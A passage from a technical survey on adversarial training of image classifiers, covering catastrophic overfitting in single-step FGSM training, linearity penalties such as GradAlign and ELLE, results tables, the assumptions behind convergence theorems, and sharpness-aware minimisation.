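f(θ, 0) + λΓ(θ) + μ|g·δ_L|,

where δ_L is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. A few gradient steps on the approximation error find δ_L. The network is never trained on the loss of an adversarial example, although the perturbed input enters through Γ.

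The gap can be a sufficient penalty by itself. Up to the error of a quadratic approximation, Qin and colleagues prove for the cross-entropy loss that

|g·δ| ≤ √(2Γ/p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A cross-entropy loss cannot have a steep slope without also curving, so reducing Γ flattens it too. In the logistic model with r = 0.1, the bound is 0.16 and the actual value at the worst perturbation is 0.08.

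Two steps were enough for this search on CIFAR-10. Using only the gap penalty, Qin and colleagues obtained 44.50% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training with two steps ended at 0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, two-step LLR reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for 30-step PGD training, and took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. Qin and colleagues evaluated the ImageNet models on only 1,000 test images. At 16/255, ten-step LLR had 6.1% robust accuracy, about the same as PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower.

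### Aligning gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept FGSM training and added a penalty, GradAlign, equal to λ times one minus the gradient alignment. It needs the gradient at only one random point per image, without a search for the worst point. The penalty does not depend on gradient length, so it does not directly flatten the loss. The table compares final robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and without early stopping.

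| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FAST-AT | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with squared l2 gradient penalty | 46.69 | 13.64 |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25 | 25.38 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76 | 29.80 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04 | 33.24 |

At 8/255, each penalty prevented the collapse. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty gave unstable results, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and GradAlign did best. This is good evidence that keeping the loss linear is enough to prevent the collapse, since all these FGSM runs used the same attack. Single-step training with GradAlign was still 4.4 points behind ten-step PGD at 16/255. GradAlign did not improve two-step PGD at 8/255, which did not collapse without it.

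GradAlign's main drawback is the extra computation. Like the gradient penalty, it needs second derivatives, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

### Checking linearity without gradients

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost by using only loss values. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b in the box around each image and a random point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them, with t between 0 and 1. The penalty is

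|f(θ, c) − (1 − t)f(θ, a) − t·f(θ, b)|².

This is zero for a linear function. For a smooth loss, the expression inside the bars is approximately −½t(1 − t) times the second derivative along b − a, so ELLE penalises squared curvature.

Random directions may largely miss curvature that is concentrated in one direction. If all the curvature lay along the FGSM perturbation, the average second-order change along b − a for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, would be about 1/4,600 of that along the FGSM perturbation. In practice the collapse is not confined to one direction, since ELLE's penalty and the misalignment of random gradients both rose sharply when FGSM training collapsed.

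ELLE added about a minute to a five-minute FGSM run, while GradAlign added almost eleven. It needs more memory because it evaluates three extra points per image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested an adaptive version, ELLE-A, which switches the penalty to full strength when the measured error is unusually large and then lets it decay. Their results on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, in per cent, are:

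| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR at a random point | 75.02 | 42.18 | 42.81 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 | 43.60 | 52.49 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

ELLE matches the more expensive penalties in robust accuracy, and at 16/255 its clean accuracy is much higher. But the GradAlign runs at 16/255 varied widely, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 20.56% under AutoAttack for GradAlign, their own method. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say they could not find settings that made GradAlign work well at large radii. The difference between penalties is therefore smaller than the effect of tuning them. None of the penalties comes within four points of ten-step PGD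 at 16/255.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that methods that don't collapse in 30 epochs of training can still collapse in 200. In the 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, FAST-BAT collapsed at most of the radii they tried, while ELLE did not collapse at any.

### Preventing collapse with noise

A linearity penalty is not the only remedy. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues proposed N-FGSM in 2022, which starts from a larger random perturbation, with each coordinate between −2r and 2r. It computes the gradient there, takes an FGSM step and does not clip the result:

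δ = η + r·sign(∇_δ f(θ, η)).

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the sign are independent, the mean square of each coordinate is 4r²/3 + r², or 2.33r², so the typical N-FGSM perturbation is 53% longer than FGSM's. However, the distance from the point where the program computes the gradient to the perturbation it trains on stays short. Training on very noisy images may also discourage noise-amplifying filters like the one in the four-filter network, which would indirectly preserve linearity.

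N-FGSM performs as well as the explicit penalties at moderate radii. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 20.59% under AutoAttack at 16/255 for the 18-layer network after 30 epochs, and adding ELLE-A left this at 20.48%. The penalty became useful when N-FGSM itself failed. On a wide residual network at 26/255, N-FGSM averaged 3.31%, and 12.22% with ELLE-A. In runs of 200 epochs with the wide network, the trade-off was visible under 20 PGD steps:

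| Radius | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86 | 39.41 |
| 16/255 | 13.75 | 18.82 |
| 26/255 | 0.00 | 14.25 |

With N-FGSM, the training loss is also no longer a lower bound on φ, because a coordinate of the perturbation can be as large as 3r. The small-set argument for weak coupling still applies, but it must cover a set three times as wide as the attacker's.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the penalties from experiments on a simple network, finding that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. The training data also matter. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2023) induced catastrophic overfitting at radii where it does not normally occur by adding small features to the training images that help to identify the class but are too weak to survive an attack.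 Measuring linearity at the start of training could not have predicted this difference, because it came from what the network later learned.

### Current results for single-step training

Recent methods combine several of these ideas. *SORA* (2026) sorts them into groups, including methods that add randomness, methods that regularise and methods that adapt the size of the attack step. Pan and Yao (2026) compare many of them under one protocol in *FastAT Benchmark*, and Pan later added a new method. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent at r = 8/255 after up to 100 epochs. The protocol keeps the version of each network with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so the table may not show a collapse late in training.

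| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FAST-AT | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

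At 8/255, the best single-step methods now match multi-step training. The fair comparison is with the last row, because weight averaging alone adds 6.2 points to PGD on CIFAR-10. LIET (Pan and others, 2025) is designed to remove label information from the attack. Pan's newer method takes about an hour per run, compared with two for PGD. It penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and it resets the weights to their running average if validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. The output penalty pushes the network to be nearly constant around each image, which is a special case of linearity.

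These methods still collapse sometimes. Pan's method failed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it, but Pan notes that zero failures in four runs is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. ELLE's average of 32.46% has a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Three runs, two near 47% and one near 3%, would produce these figures. If that is what happened, the claim that ELLE never collapses does not hold under this protocol.

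Pan's comparison stops at 8/255, so the evidence for 16/255 is older. At 16/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign have each reached about 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.77% for ten-step PGD in the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Single-step training can avoid the collapse at this radius, but it has not matched PGD.

### What a small gap guarantees

A small linearity gap does give a convergence guarantee, because it bounds the shortfall ν of the FGSM attack. Let δ\* be the true worst perturbation. The linearised loss misestimates the true loss by at most Γ at both δ\* and δ̂, and δ̂ maximises the linearised loss, so

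f(θ, δ\*) ≤ f(θ, 0) + g·δ\* + Γ ≤ f(θ, 0) + g·δ̂ + Γ ≤ f(θ, δ̂) + 2Γ.

Hence ν ≤ 2Γ. Substituting this into the earlier inequality for inexact attacks gives

v·G ≥ ½‖G‖² − 4L_θθΓ,

where v is the gradient that FGSM training uses and G is the gradient of the Moreau envelope of φ. A short enough step lowers the envelope whenever ‖G‖ exceeds √(8L_θθΓ). If the parameter gradients have length at most B, adding up T steps with learning rate η gives

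average of ‖G‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2L_θθηB² + 8L_θθ·(average of Γ),

where Δ is the height of the envelope above its minimum at the start. With η of order 1/√T, the first two terms vanish as training continues and the last remains as a floor. The gap only has to be small at the parameters that training actually visits, and an average over the training images is enough, so a few badly nonlinear images do little harm.

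The guarantee is weak at the gaps that researchers have measured. Qin and colleagues saw a gap of 10 in one-step training, and the gap was typically 0.1 in the networks they trained with four or more steps. If L_θθ were 1, these gaps would leave floors of 8.9 and 0.89 on the gradient norm. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would require a gap of 0.00125.

Measuring the gap also does not prove an upper bound on it. Finding Γ is a nonconcave maximisation, and Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 gradient steps, which can underestimate it but not overestimate it. Gradient alignment and ELLE's penalty are computed at random points, so they do not give an upper bound either. A small gap in one epoch does not guarantee a small gap in the next, as the collapse in alignment from 0.95 to 0.05 shows.

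The inequality above applies to a step along −v, but GradAlign and ELLE add the gradient of their penalty to v. Near a stationary point of φ, this added term can be larger than G and point in a different direction. Training may then converge to a point that is stationary for the penalised objective but not for φ, even if the penalty keeps the attack accurate.

A large gap does not prove that FGSM training fails. In the logistic model at r = 0.5, the gap of 0.257 allows a shortfall of up to 0.51, but the actual shortfall is zero. Comparing the losses under FGSM and PGD estimates the shortfall more directly. Before the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the two losses differed by at most 5% on average. At a loss of 1.5, a 5% difference would be a shortfall of 0.075, which gives a floor of 0.55 when L_θθ = 1. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, so the true floor could be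 higher.

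## Whether neural networks meet the smoothness and boundedness assumptions

The floors on the gradient norm just calculated assume L_θθ = 1. In general, a network of ReLU units has no finite L_θθ, L_θδ or L_δδ. Smooth activations make all three constants finite as long as the parameters stay bounded, but the small-set theorem also requires them to be very small.

### What four theorems assume

The table compares Wang and colleagues' theorem for near-exact attacks, Ostrovskii and colleagues' theorem for linear models, Zhang and colleagues' analysis of FAST-BAT, and the 2025 theorem of Khanduri and colleagues, who smooth the bilevel problem with random perturbations.

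| Theorem | Smoothness | Curvature in δ | Perturbation set | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact attack | L_θθ, L_θδ and L_δθ finite; no condition on L_δδ | training loss strongly concave | compact box | no bias, variance at most σ² |
| Linear model on a small set | L_θθ, L_θδ and L_δδ finite; mixed derivatives M change with θ at a rate of at most τ | no condition on its sign | convex and compact, with a diameter of order ε | none, since it uses full gradients |
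| FAST-BAT | the composite loss F has a finite smoothness constant | surrogate strongly concave by design | compact box | bias β, variance up to σ²(1 + ‖∇F‖²) |
| Randomly smoothed bilevel problem | attack objective twice continuously differentiable | attack objective strongly convex, to be minimised | compact, with linear constraints | the algorithm adds its own perturbations |

All four also need a loss that is bounded below, since otherwise its gradient could stay large indefinitely. Cross-entropy meets this condition because it is never negative. The compactness assumption is just as easy to meet, because the box of allowed perturbations around an image is compact. Compactness guarantees that a worst perturbation exists. If δ could be any real number, for example, the loss θδ would have no maximum unless θ were zero.

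The coupling constant L_θδ bounds how much the parameter gradient can change per unit of error in the attack's perturbation. For the loss θ·sin(100δ), L_θδ is 100, and the perturbations −4/255 and 4/255 give θ-gradients of almost −1 and 1. An attack that misses the best perturbation by eight brightness steps can therefore reverse the parameter update. Wang and colleagues list L_δθ as a separate constant, but it equals L_θδ for a twice differentiable loss, because the matrix of mixed second derivatives, M, has the same norm as its transpose.

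Only the linear-model theorem needs L_δδ, which it uses to bound the Taylor error across the whole perturbation set. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it doesn't depend on a single linear approximation over that set, and the theorem for near-exact attacks relies on strong concavity instead.

The noise conditions are mild if the parameters are bounded. If each example's gradient has norm at most B, the average gradient over b independently drawn examples has variance at most B²/b. Zhang and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Wang and colleagues, because they allow the variance to grow with the gradient.

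### One ReLU unit

A single unit can make all three smoothness constants infinite. Let the score be max(0, b + δ), where the bias b is the only parameter, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−score)). As b + δ rises through zero, the slopes in b and δ both jump from 0 to −0.5. The slopes at two points on either side of the jump therefore differ by about 0.5, however close the points are.

The attacker's best choice is δ = −r, so the worst-case loss φ is log(1 + e^(−max(0, b − r))), whose slope drops abruptly at b = r. Adding a quadratic cannot make a function with such a drop convex, so φ is not weakly convex. The descent argument based on the Moreau envelope therefore fails even when the attack is exact.

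Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling violate the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem. They argue that a small value of FOSC still gives a convergence guarantee because it ensures an approximate maximiser. But their first assumption requires ∇_θ f to change at a bounded rate, which is stronger than the continuity that Danskin's theorem requires. Where f has a kink in θ, this assumption fails however accurate the attack is.

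### Why a zero Hessian is not enough

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the outputs have zero second derivatives with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues use this to justify setting the Hessian of the attack loss to zero, but the loss is a curved function of the outputs. In the two-weight logistic model, the score is linear, yet the loss has a curvature of 0.98 along w at the clean input, about 19 times the quadratic weight λ = 0.051 that FAST-BAT uses at r = 8/255.

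Even a Hessian that is zero almost everywhere does not bound the Taylor error. Suppose a loss starts flat at δ = 0 and its slope rises by 0.01 at every positive multiple of 0.001. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and its Taylor expansion at the clean input predicts no increase. At δ = 0.1, however, the loss has risen by 0.0495, close to the 0.05 rise of a parabola with curvature 10. The whole increase comes from the kinks, which the Hessian at any one point does not capture.

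Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation by measuring the accuracy of the trained models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Activation | 8/255, Hessian set to zero | 8/255, Hessian included | 16/255, Hessian set to zero | 16/255, Hessian included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.83 | 49.13 | 27.69 | 27.82 |
| Softplus | 49.67 | 49.74 | 25.59 | 25.54 |
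| Swish | 45.90 | 45.97 | 23.81 | 23.99 |

The Softplus and Swish rows weaken the argument they are meant to support. Networks with these activations are not piecewise linear, so the original reason for a zero Hessian does not apply to them, but including the Hessian still changes their accuracy by at most 0.18 points, compared with at most 0.30 points for ReLU. This is probably because the learning rate α₂ of the implicit gradient is only about 1% of α₁ or less, so accuracy hardly depends on this term. The experiment is a good reason to omit the Hessian and save the roughly 30% extra computing time, but it does not estimate the Hessian's size.

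### Strong concavity fails on every linear piece

The assumption that the loss is strongly concave in δ is harder to satisfy than the smoothness assumptions. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores. If the batch-normalisation statistics are fixed, the scores are affine in the input on each piece of a ReLU network, so the loss is convex there. A function cannot be both convex and strongly concave on the same open region, so no such network satisfies the assumption at any training image. Using a difference between two class scores as the loss, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack, would not help, because that difference is affine on each piece and therefore not strongly concave.

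Smooth activations remove this contradiction, but the assumption has to hold for every θ. If all the weights in the first layer are zero, the loss does not depend on δ and has no curvature. One would have to exclude such parameters and then show that the loss curves downwards in all of the thousands of input directions.

For support, Wang and colleagues cite the link between robust optimisation and distributionally robust optimisation, as in the work of Sinha and colleagues. In that work, the loss minus (γ/2)‖δ‖₂² is concave, but the loss itself need not be. With ReLU units, even this argument fails, because the loss can have upward kinks in δ that no finite γ makes concave.

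Wang and colleagues also remark that the inner problem becomes more concave in a smaller ball. A smaller ball may leave out regions where the loss curves upwards, but it does not change the curvature at the clean image. A smooth loss is closer to linear in a smaller ball, which also makes the attack easier but does not give a positive μ.

### Smooth activations and bounded weights

Softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, replaces the corner of ReLU with a smooth curve. Its second derivative is at most β/4, and it differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/β. To stay within 0.01 of ReLU everywhere, β must be at least 69, so the second derivative of a single unit can reach about 17. Approximating ReLU more closely therefore makes the constants in the theorem larger.

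A network can train well without imitating ReLU closely. In the table above, with the Hessian set to zero, Softplus's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher than ReLU's at 8/255 and 2.1 points lower at 16/255. Its clean accuracy is within half a point of ReLU's at both radii. Swish does worse, losing 2.9 points of robust accuracy and 6.1 points of clean accuracy at 8/255. An experimenter who wants finite constants can therefore use Softplus with little loss of accuracy, at least in this method and architecture.

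For neural networks, the constants are finite only on a bounded set of parameters. In logistic regression, the second derivative in the weights is at most a quarter of the squared length of the input, however large the weights are. With one more layer, the second derivative can grow with the weights. For a score w₂w₁x, the second derivative of the loss in w₁ is w₂²x²/4 at w₁ = 0, so with x = 1 it is 0.25 for w₂ = 1 and 25 for w₂ = 10. The theorem of Ostrovskii and colleagues permits an unbounded parameter set, but L_θθ must then hold over all of it. An algorithm that projects the parameters back into a ball meets this requirement, but ordinary training does not project.

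Weight decay has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues trained with a decay of 0.0005, which adds 0.00025·‖θ‖² to the loss. If the total loss is at most 2.3, roughly that of a random guess among ten classes, then ‖θ‖² is at most 9,200. But bounds that follow from the norm alone are too loose to be useful in a deep network. For a plain 18-layer network, the usual bound on how sensitive the outputs are to the input is the product of the layers' norms. If ‖θ‖² is 9,200 and is divided evenly between the layers, each layer has a norm of 22.6 and the product is about 10²⁴.

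### Semi-smooth networks and the region training visits

Wang and colleagues also defend their smoothness assumption by citing proofs that the loss of an overparameterised network is semi-smooth. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for its own assumption. In one step, a semi-smooth loss can rise by at most the usual quadratic bound plus a term proportional to the length of the step.

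This property is weaker than the one the theorem uses. The additional term does not become negligible for short steps, so the gradient need not change at a bounded rate. The cited proofs also concern the loss as a function of the weights, for very wide networks. They do not cover L_θδ or L_δθ, which involve changes in the input, as do two of the three inequalities that Wang and colleagues assume.

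A better defence is that the proofs need the constants to hold only in a narrow tube around the path that training takes, where they may be far below the worst case. The theorem for near-exact attacks uses the smoothness of φ only along the segments between successive iterates, and the envelope argument compares each iterate θ with a point ‖G‖/(2L_θθ) away.

However, the step size has to be set before the run, and the tube is only known afterwards. Wang and colleagues require a step size η of at most 1/L, where L is at least L_θθ. The sharpness that Feng and Paudice tracked is a lower bound on L_θθ, so the condition fails whenever the sharpness exceeds 1/η. In clean training the sharpness generally settled around 2/η, twice that limit. If the experimenter lowers η to satisfy the condition, the sharpness can be expected to rise until it is too large again. In adversarial training the sharpness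 kept changing, so a constant measured early in a run would not have applied to the rest of it.

### Why φ has kinks even when the loss is smooth

Suppose that smooth activations and bounded weights have settled the matter for f. The max-function φ can still have kinks, because the worst perturbation can jump. For the loss (θ − 1)²/2 + 10θδ with δ between −r and r, the attacker chooses δ = r for positive θ and −r for negative θ, so

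φ(θ) = (θ − 1)²/2 + 10r|θ|.

The slope of φ jumps by 20r at θ = 0. For r below 0.1, the minimum is at θ = 1 − 10r, where φ is smooth, and training may never reach the kink. For r of 0.1 or more, the minimum is at the kink. A larger radius therefore increases the jump in slope and can also move the minimum to the point where the jump occurs.

Xiao and colleagues use a lemma that bounds the roughness in general. They credit it to a 2020 paper by Liu and others. If v₁ and v₂ are subgradients of φ at θ₁ and θ₂, then

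‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_z·r.

Here L_z, like L_θδ, bounds how fast the θ-gradient changes with δ, but with δ measured in the norm of the attack. In the proof, the first term comes from moving from θ₁ to θ₂ with the perturbation fixed. The second comes from replacing one worst perturbation with the other, because two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart. Xiao and colleagues call such a function η-approximately smooth, with η = 2L_z·r. (This η is a constant of the loss, not a learning rate.) In the example above, L_z is 10 and the jump of 20r equals η exactly, so the lemma cannot be improved without further assumptions.

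They note that approximate smoothness does not improve the convergence rate over that of a general function with kinks. This is right if the tolerance ε goes to zero at a fixed radius. It is too pessimistic for tolerances well above η. Approximate smoothness implies that a step of length ‖s‖ raises φ by at most

v·s + (L_θθ/2)‖s‖² + η‖s‖.

With an exact attack and the step s = −v/L_θθ, φ falls by at least (½‖v‖² − η‖v‖)/L_θθ. If ‖v‖ is at least 4η, the decrease is at least ‖v‖²/(4L_θθ), half of what is guaranteed for a smooth loss. So ‖v‖ drops below ε after on the order of ε⁻² updates, if ε ≥ 4η. Ostrovskii and colleagues obtain the same rate under weak coupling, also because the set is so small that the kinks are small compared with the tolerance.

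Xiao and colleagues developed the property to study generalisation, which is the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. They also assume that the loss changes with θ at a rate of at most L. If it is convex in θ, the expected gap is at most

L(η + 2L/n)

times the sum of the learning rates, for n training examples. At r = 8/255, η is 0.063·L_z, while 2L/n is 0.00004·L for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Unless L_z is less than about L/1,570, the term from the kinks is the larger of the two, and it does not shrink with more data. This bound fits the observation that robust accuracy on test images declines during long training. It relies on convexity, which networks lack.

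### The diameter for one CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. At r = 8/255, the diameter of the box is

D = 2 × (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 3.48.

The condition for the linear model, 200·min(L_θδ, √(L_θθL_δδ))·D ≤ ε, then requires the minimum to be at most ε/696, which is 0.00014 for a tolerance of 0.1. Restricting pixels to their valid range helps only slightly. A fully black or white pixel can move in only one direction, which halves its range, so the diameter is at least 1.74 and the minimum must still be at most ε/348.

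Other standard settings are no easier. The ImageNet row assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Setting | Coordinates | D | Largest value of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, r = 0.3 | 784 | 16.8 | ε/3,360 |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | 3,072 | 3.48 | ε/696 |
| CIFAR-10, r = 16/255 | 3,072 | 6.96 | ε/1,391 |
| ImageNet, r = 2/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | ε/1,217 |

Ostrovskii and colleagues give adversarial training as a prominent application because an attack has to be small to stay imperceptible. But whether an attack is visible depends on how much each pixel changes, while the theorem uses the Euclidean norm, which also grows with the number of pixels. A change of two brightness steps per pixel on ImageNet therefore has almost as large a norm as a change of 16 on CIFAR-10.

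The condition is easier to judge when it is put in terms of what the attacker can do. L_θδ·D is the theorem's bound on how far a change of perturbation can move the parameter gradient. If coupling is weak, this bound must be at most 0.5% of the tolerance. If coupling is strong, the condition limits the linearity gap, the largest error of the linear approximation in the box. The Taylor bound on this gap is L_δδD²/8, and the condition makes it at most

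ε²/(320,000·L_θθ).

For ε = 0.1 and L_θθ = 1, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Qin and colleagues measured gaps of about 0.1, roughly three million times as large, in networks trained with four or more attack steps. With a gap of 0.1, the strong-coupling condition fails for every tolerance below 179·√L_θθ.

Much of the 179 comes from the constant 200. When L_θθ = 1, the proof's bound for a centred box gives an error of at least 0.89 at this gap, the same as the floor calculated directly from the gap. A sharper constant could therefore reduce 179 to about 0.9, but not to 0.1.

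The extra constant τ also stops being negligible when D = 3.48. The theorem replaces L_θθ by L_θθ + 2τD, because the linearised loss contains the input gradient. Ostrovskii and colleagues treat this correction as minor because D is of order ε in their setting, but here it is about 7τ. Even where every condition holds, the published number of updates is between 210,000 and 280,000 for ε = 0.1, weak coupling, and a value of 1 for both the corrected L_θθ and the initial height of φ above its minimum. Each update uses the whole training set.

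The condition is no stricter when all 50,000 training images are taken together. The combined perturbation has 154 million coordinates, and the set of allowed perturbations has a diameter of about 778, but L_θδ and L_δδ are correspondingly smaller for the average loss. In terms of the constants for one image, the limit is still ε/696.

### Measuring the perturbation in the attack's own norm

The factor √3,072 ≈ 55 appears because the theorem measures perturbations by their Euclidean length. Under weak coupling, the proof needs only a bound on how much the θ-gradient can change within the box, so Xiao and colleagues' bound, 2L_z·r, can replace L_θδ·D. The condition for ordinary training on clean data then changes from 24·L_θδ·D ≤ ε to 48·L_z·r ≤ ε. At r = 8/255, the new condition requires L_z ≤ 0.66ε, whereas the original required L_θδ ≤ ε/83.

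Part of this gain is only apparent, because L_z can be up to 55 times as large as L_θδ. If the loss is θ times the sum of all the coordinates of δ, L_z is 55 times as large and the two conditions agree. If the loss is θ times a single coordinate, both constants are 1 and the new condition allows a radius 55 times as large. Most networks presumably lie between these extremes. An attack aligned with the gradient combines small effects from many pixels, which suggests that the gain is usually well below 55.

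This version also allows ReLU kinks in δ, because the change in the θ-gradient across the box is finite when the parameters are bounded, even if the gradient jumps. Kinks in θ remain a problem because the argument still requires a finite L_θθ.

### What measurements say about the constants

Wang et al., Ostrovskii et al. and Zhang et al. do not estimate L_θθ, L_θδ or L_δδ for a trained network. Wang et al. instead report accuracy, loss and FOSC. Their networks contain max-pooling, so the constants they assume would not exist. Some measurements made for other purposes do give lower bounds on such constants.

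For d coordinates, a linearity gap Γ implies that L_δδ is at least 2Γ/(r²d). With r²d = 3.02, L_δδ is at least 0.07 for Qin and colleagues' robust networks, which have a gap of 0.1, and at least 6.6 for their networks trained with one or two attack steps, which have a gap of about 10. Training alone can therefore change the lower bound a hundredfold for the same architecture. These lower bounds average the curvature over the whole box and can be far below the true constant, which is infinite if the network contains kinks.

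The coupling constant is the least documented of the three, although it determines whether weak coupling applies. A lower bound would take little computation. It is the length of the difference between the parameter gradients at the clean and attacked images, divided by the length of the perturbation. In the two-weight logistic model, this gave 0.71. If a CIFAR-10 network had the same value, the published condition would hold only for tolerances above about 490 with the linear model and 59 with ordinary training.

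## The same approximation applied to weights and embeddings

When the perturbation is added to the weights, the loss depends only on the sum θ + δ, so L_θθ, L_θδ and L_δδ are the same number, written β below, and the coupling constant needs no separate estimate. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a widely used training method, has this form. It computes its perturbation from a linearised loss, as FGSM training does, but its convergence theory is further developed. Researchers have since applied the same step to the weights and hidden states of language models to make safety training harder to undo.

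### The SAM update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted better accuracy on new data, not resistance to an attacker. Networks often generalise better from parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. Let ℓ(θ) be the average training loss. Apart from a weight-decay term, SAM's problem is

minimise over θ: φ(θ) = max ℓ(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

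Let g now be the gradient ∇ℓ(θ) in the weights. The linearised loss is ℓ(θ) + g·δ, and its maximiser over the l2 ball is δ̂ = r·g/‖g‖. Substituting this gives the surrogate ℓ(θ + δ̂), whose gradient has two terms because δ̂ depends on θ:

∇ℓ(θ + δ̂) + (r/‖g‖)·HP·∇ℓ(θ + δ̂).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at θ, and P = I − ggᵀ/‖g‖² removes the component along g. SAM drops the second term and updates θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ + δ̂). Each update takes two gradient evaluations.

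The dropped term is zero when δ̂ is the exact worst perturbation, because the gradient at θ + δ̂ then points along g. This agrees with Danskin's theorem. When δ̂ is not exact, dropping the term can make the gradient less accurate. For ℓ(θ) = (θ₁² + 4θ₂²)/2 at θ = (0.3, 0.1) with r = 0.05, SAM uses the gradient (0.330, 0.560). Adding the dropped term gives (0.324, 0.577), which is much closer to the true gradient of φ, (0.325, 0.574). But when Foret and colleagues included the term in an initial experiment, performance got worse, and they did not establish why.

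On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6% with the strongest data augmentation tested. Ordinary training ran for twice as many epochs to compensate for the second gradient that SAM computes at each step.

### A constant radius on a quadratic

The simplest failure needs one parameter. Let ℓ(θ) = θ²/2, so that β = 1 and g = θ. The SAM update is

θ ← θ − η(θ + r·sign(θ)).

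With η = 1, every update lands on r or −r, so the gradient norm stays at r. Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove more generally that the gradient norm stays at βr on βθ²/2 with step size 1/β. For other step sizes below 2, Oikonomou and Loizou (2026), in *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show that SAM has a two-point cycle on θ²/2 at ±ηr/(2 − η). For r = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is ±0.0026. Smaller values of |θ| grow and larger ones shrink, so SAM doesn't reach the minimum unless an update happens to land on it.

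SAM cycles here because it takes constant steps at a kink, not because of the linearisation. The linearised perturbation, r·sign(θ), is the true worst case, so φ(θ) = (|θ| + r)²/2 and SAM is exact subgradient descent on φ. On the cycle, the gradient of the Moreau envelope is 0.067 for η = 1 and 0.0053 for η = 0.1, so smaller steps do bring SAM closer to a stationary point of φ.

### Rates, and a failure that smaller steps do not cure

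*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) analyses SAM as practitioners run it, with a constant radius and a normalised gradient. It assumes that β is finite and, for nonconvex losses, that ℓ is bounded below. With mini-batches, it also assumes that the gradient noise has bounded variance.

| Training loss | Gradients | Bound after T updates |
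|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | full | best loss within order 1/T² of the minimum, up to logarithms |
| Convex | full | average ‖∇ℓ‖² of order 1/√T |
| Nonconvex | full | average ‖∇ℓ‖² of order 1/T, plus β²r² |
| Nonconvex | independent mini-batches for the two gradients | average ‖∇ℓ‖² of order 1/√T, plus β²r² |
| Nonconvex, with bounded gradients | same mini-batch for both | smallest expected ‖∇ℓ‖ of order T^(−1/4), plus 3.24βr |

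The first two rows rely on a step size that shrinks as the planned number of updates grows. In the quadratic, a step size of order 1/T puts the cycle at a distance of order r/T from the minimum, and the loss there is half the square of that distance, which gives the 1/T².

In the nonconvex rows, more updates do not remove the last term. The floor on the gradient norm is βr, which for r = 0.05 and β = 10 is 0.5. To show that the floor is real, Si and Yun construct the loss

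ℓ(θ) = (9βr²/25π²)·sin(5πθ/(3r)),

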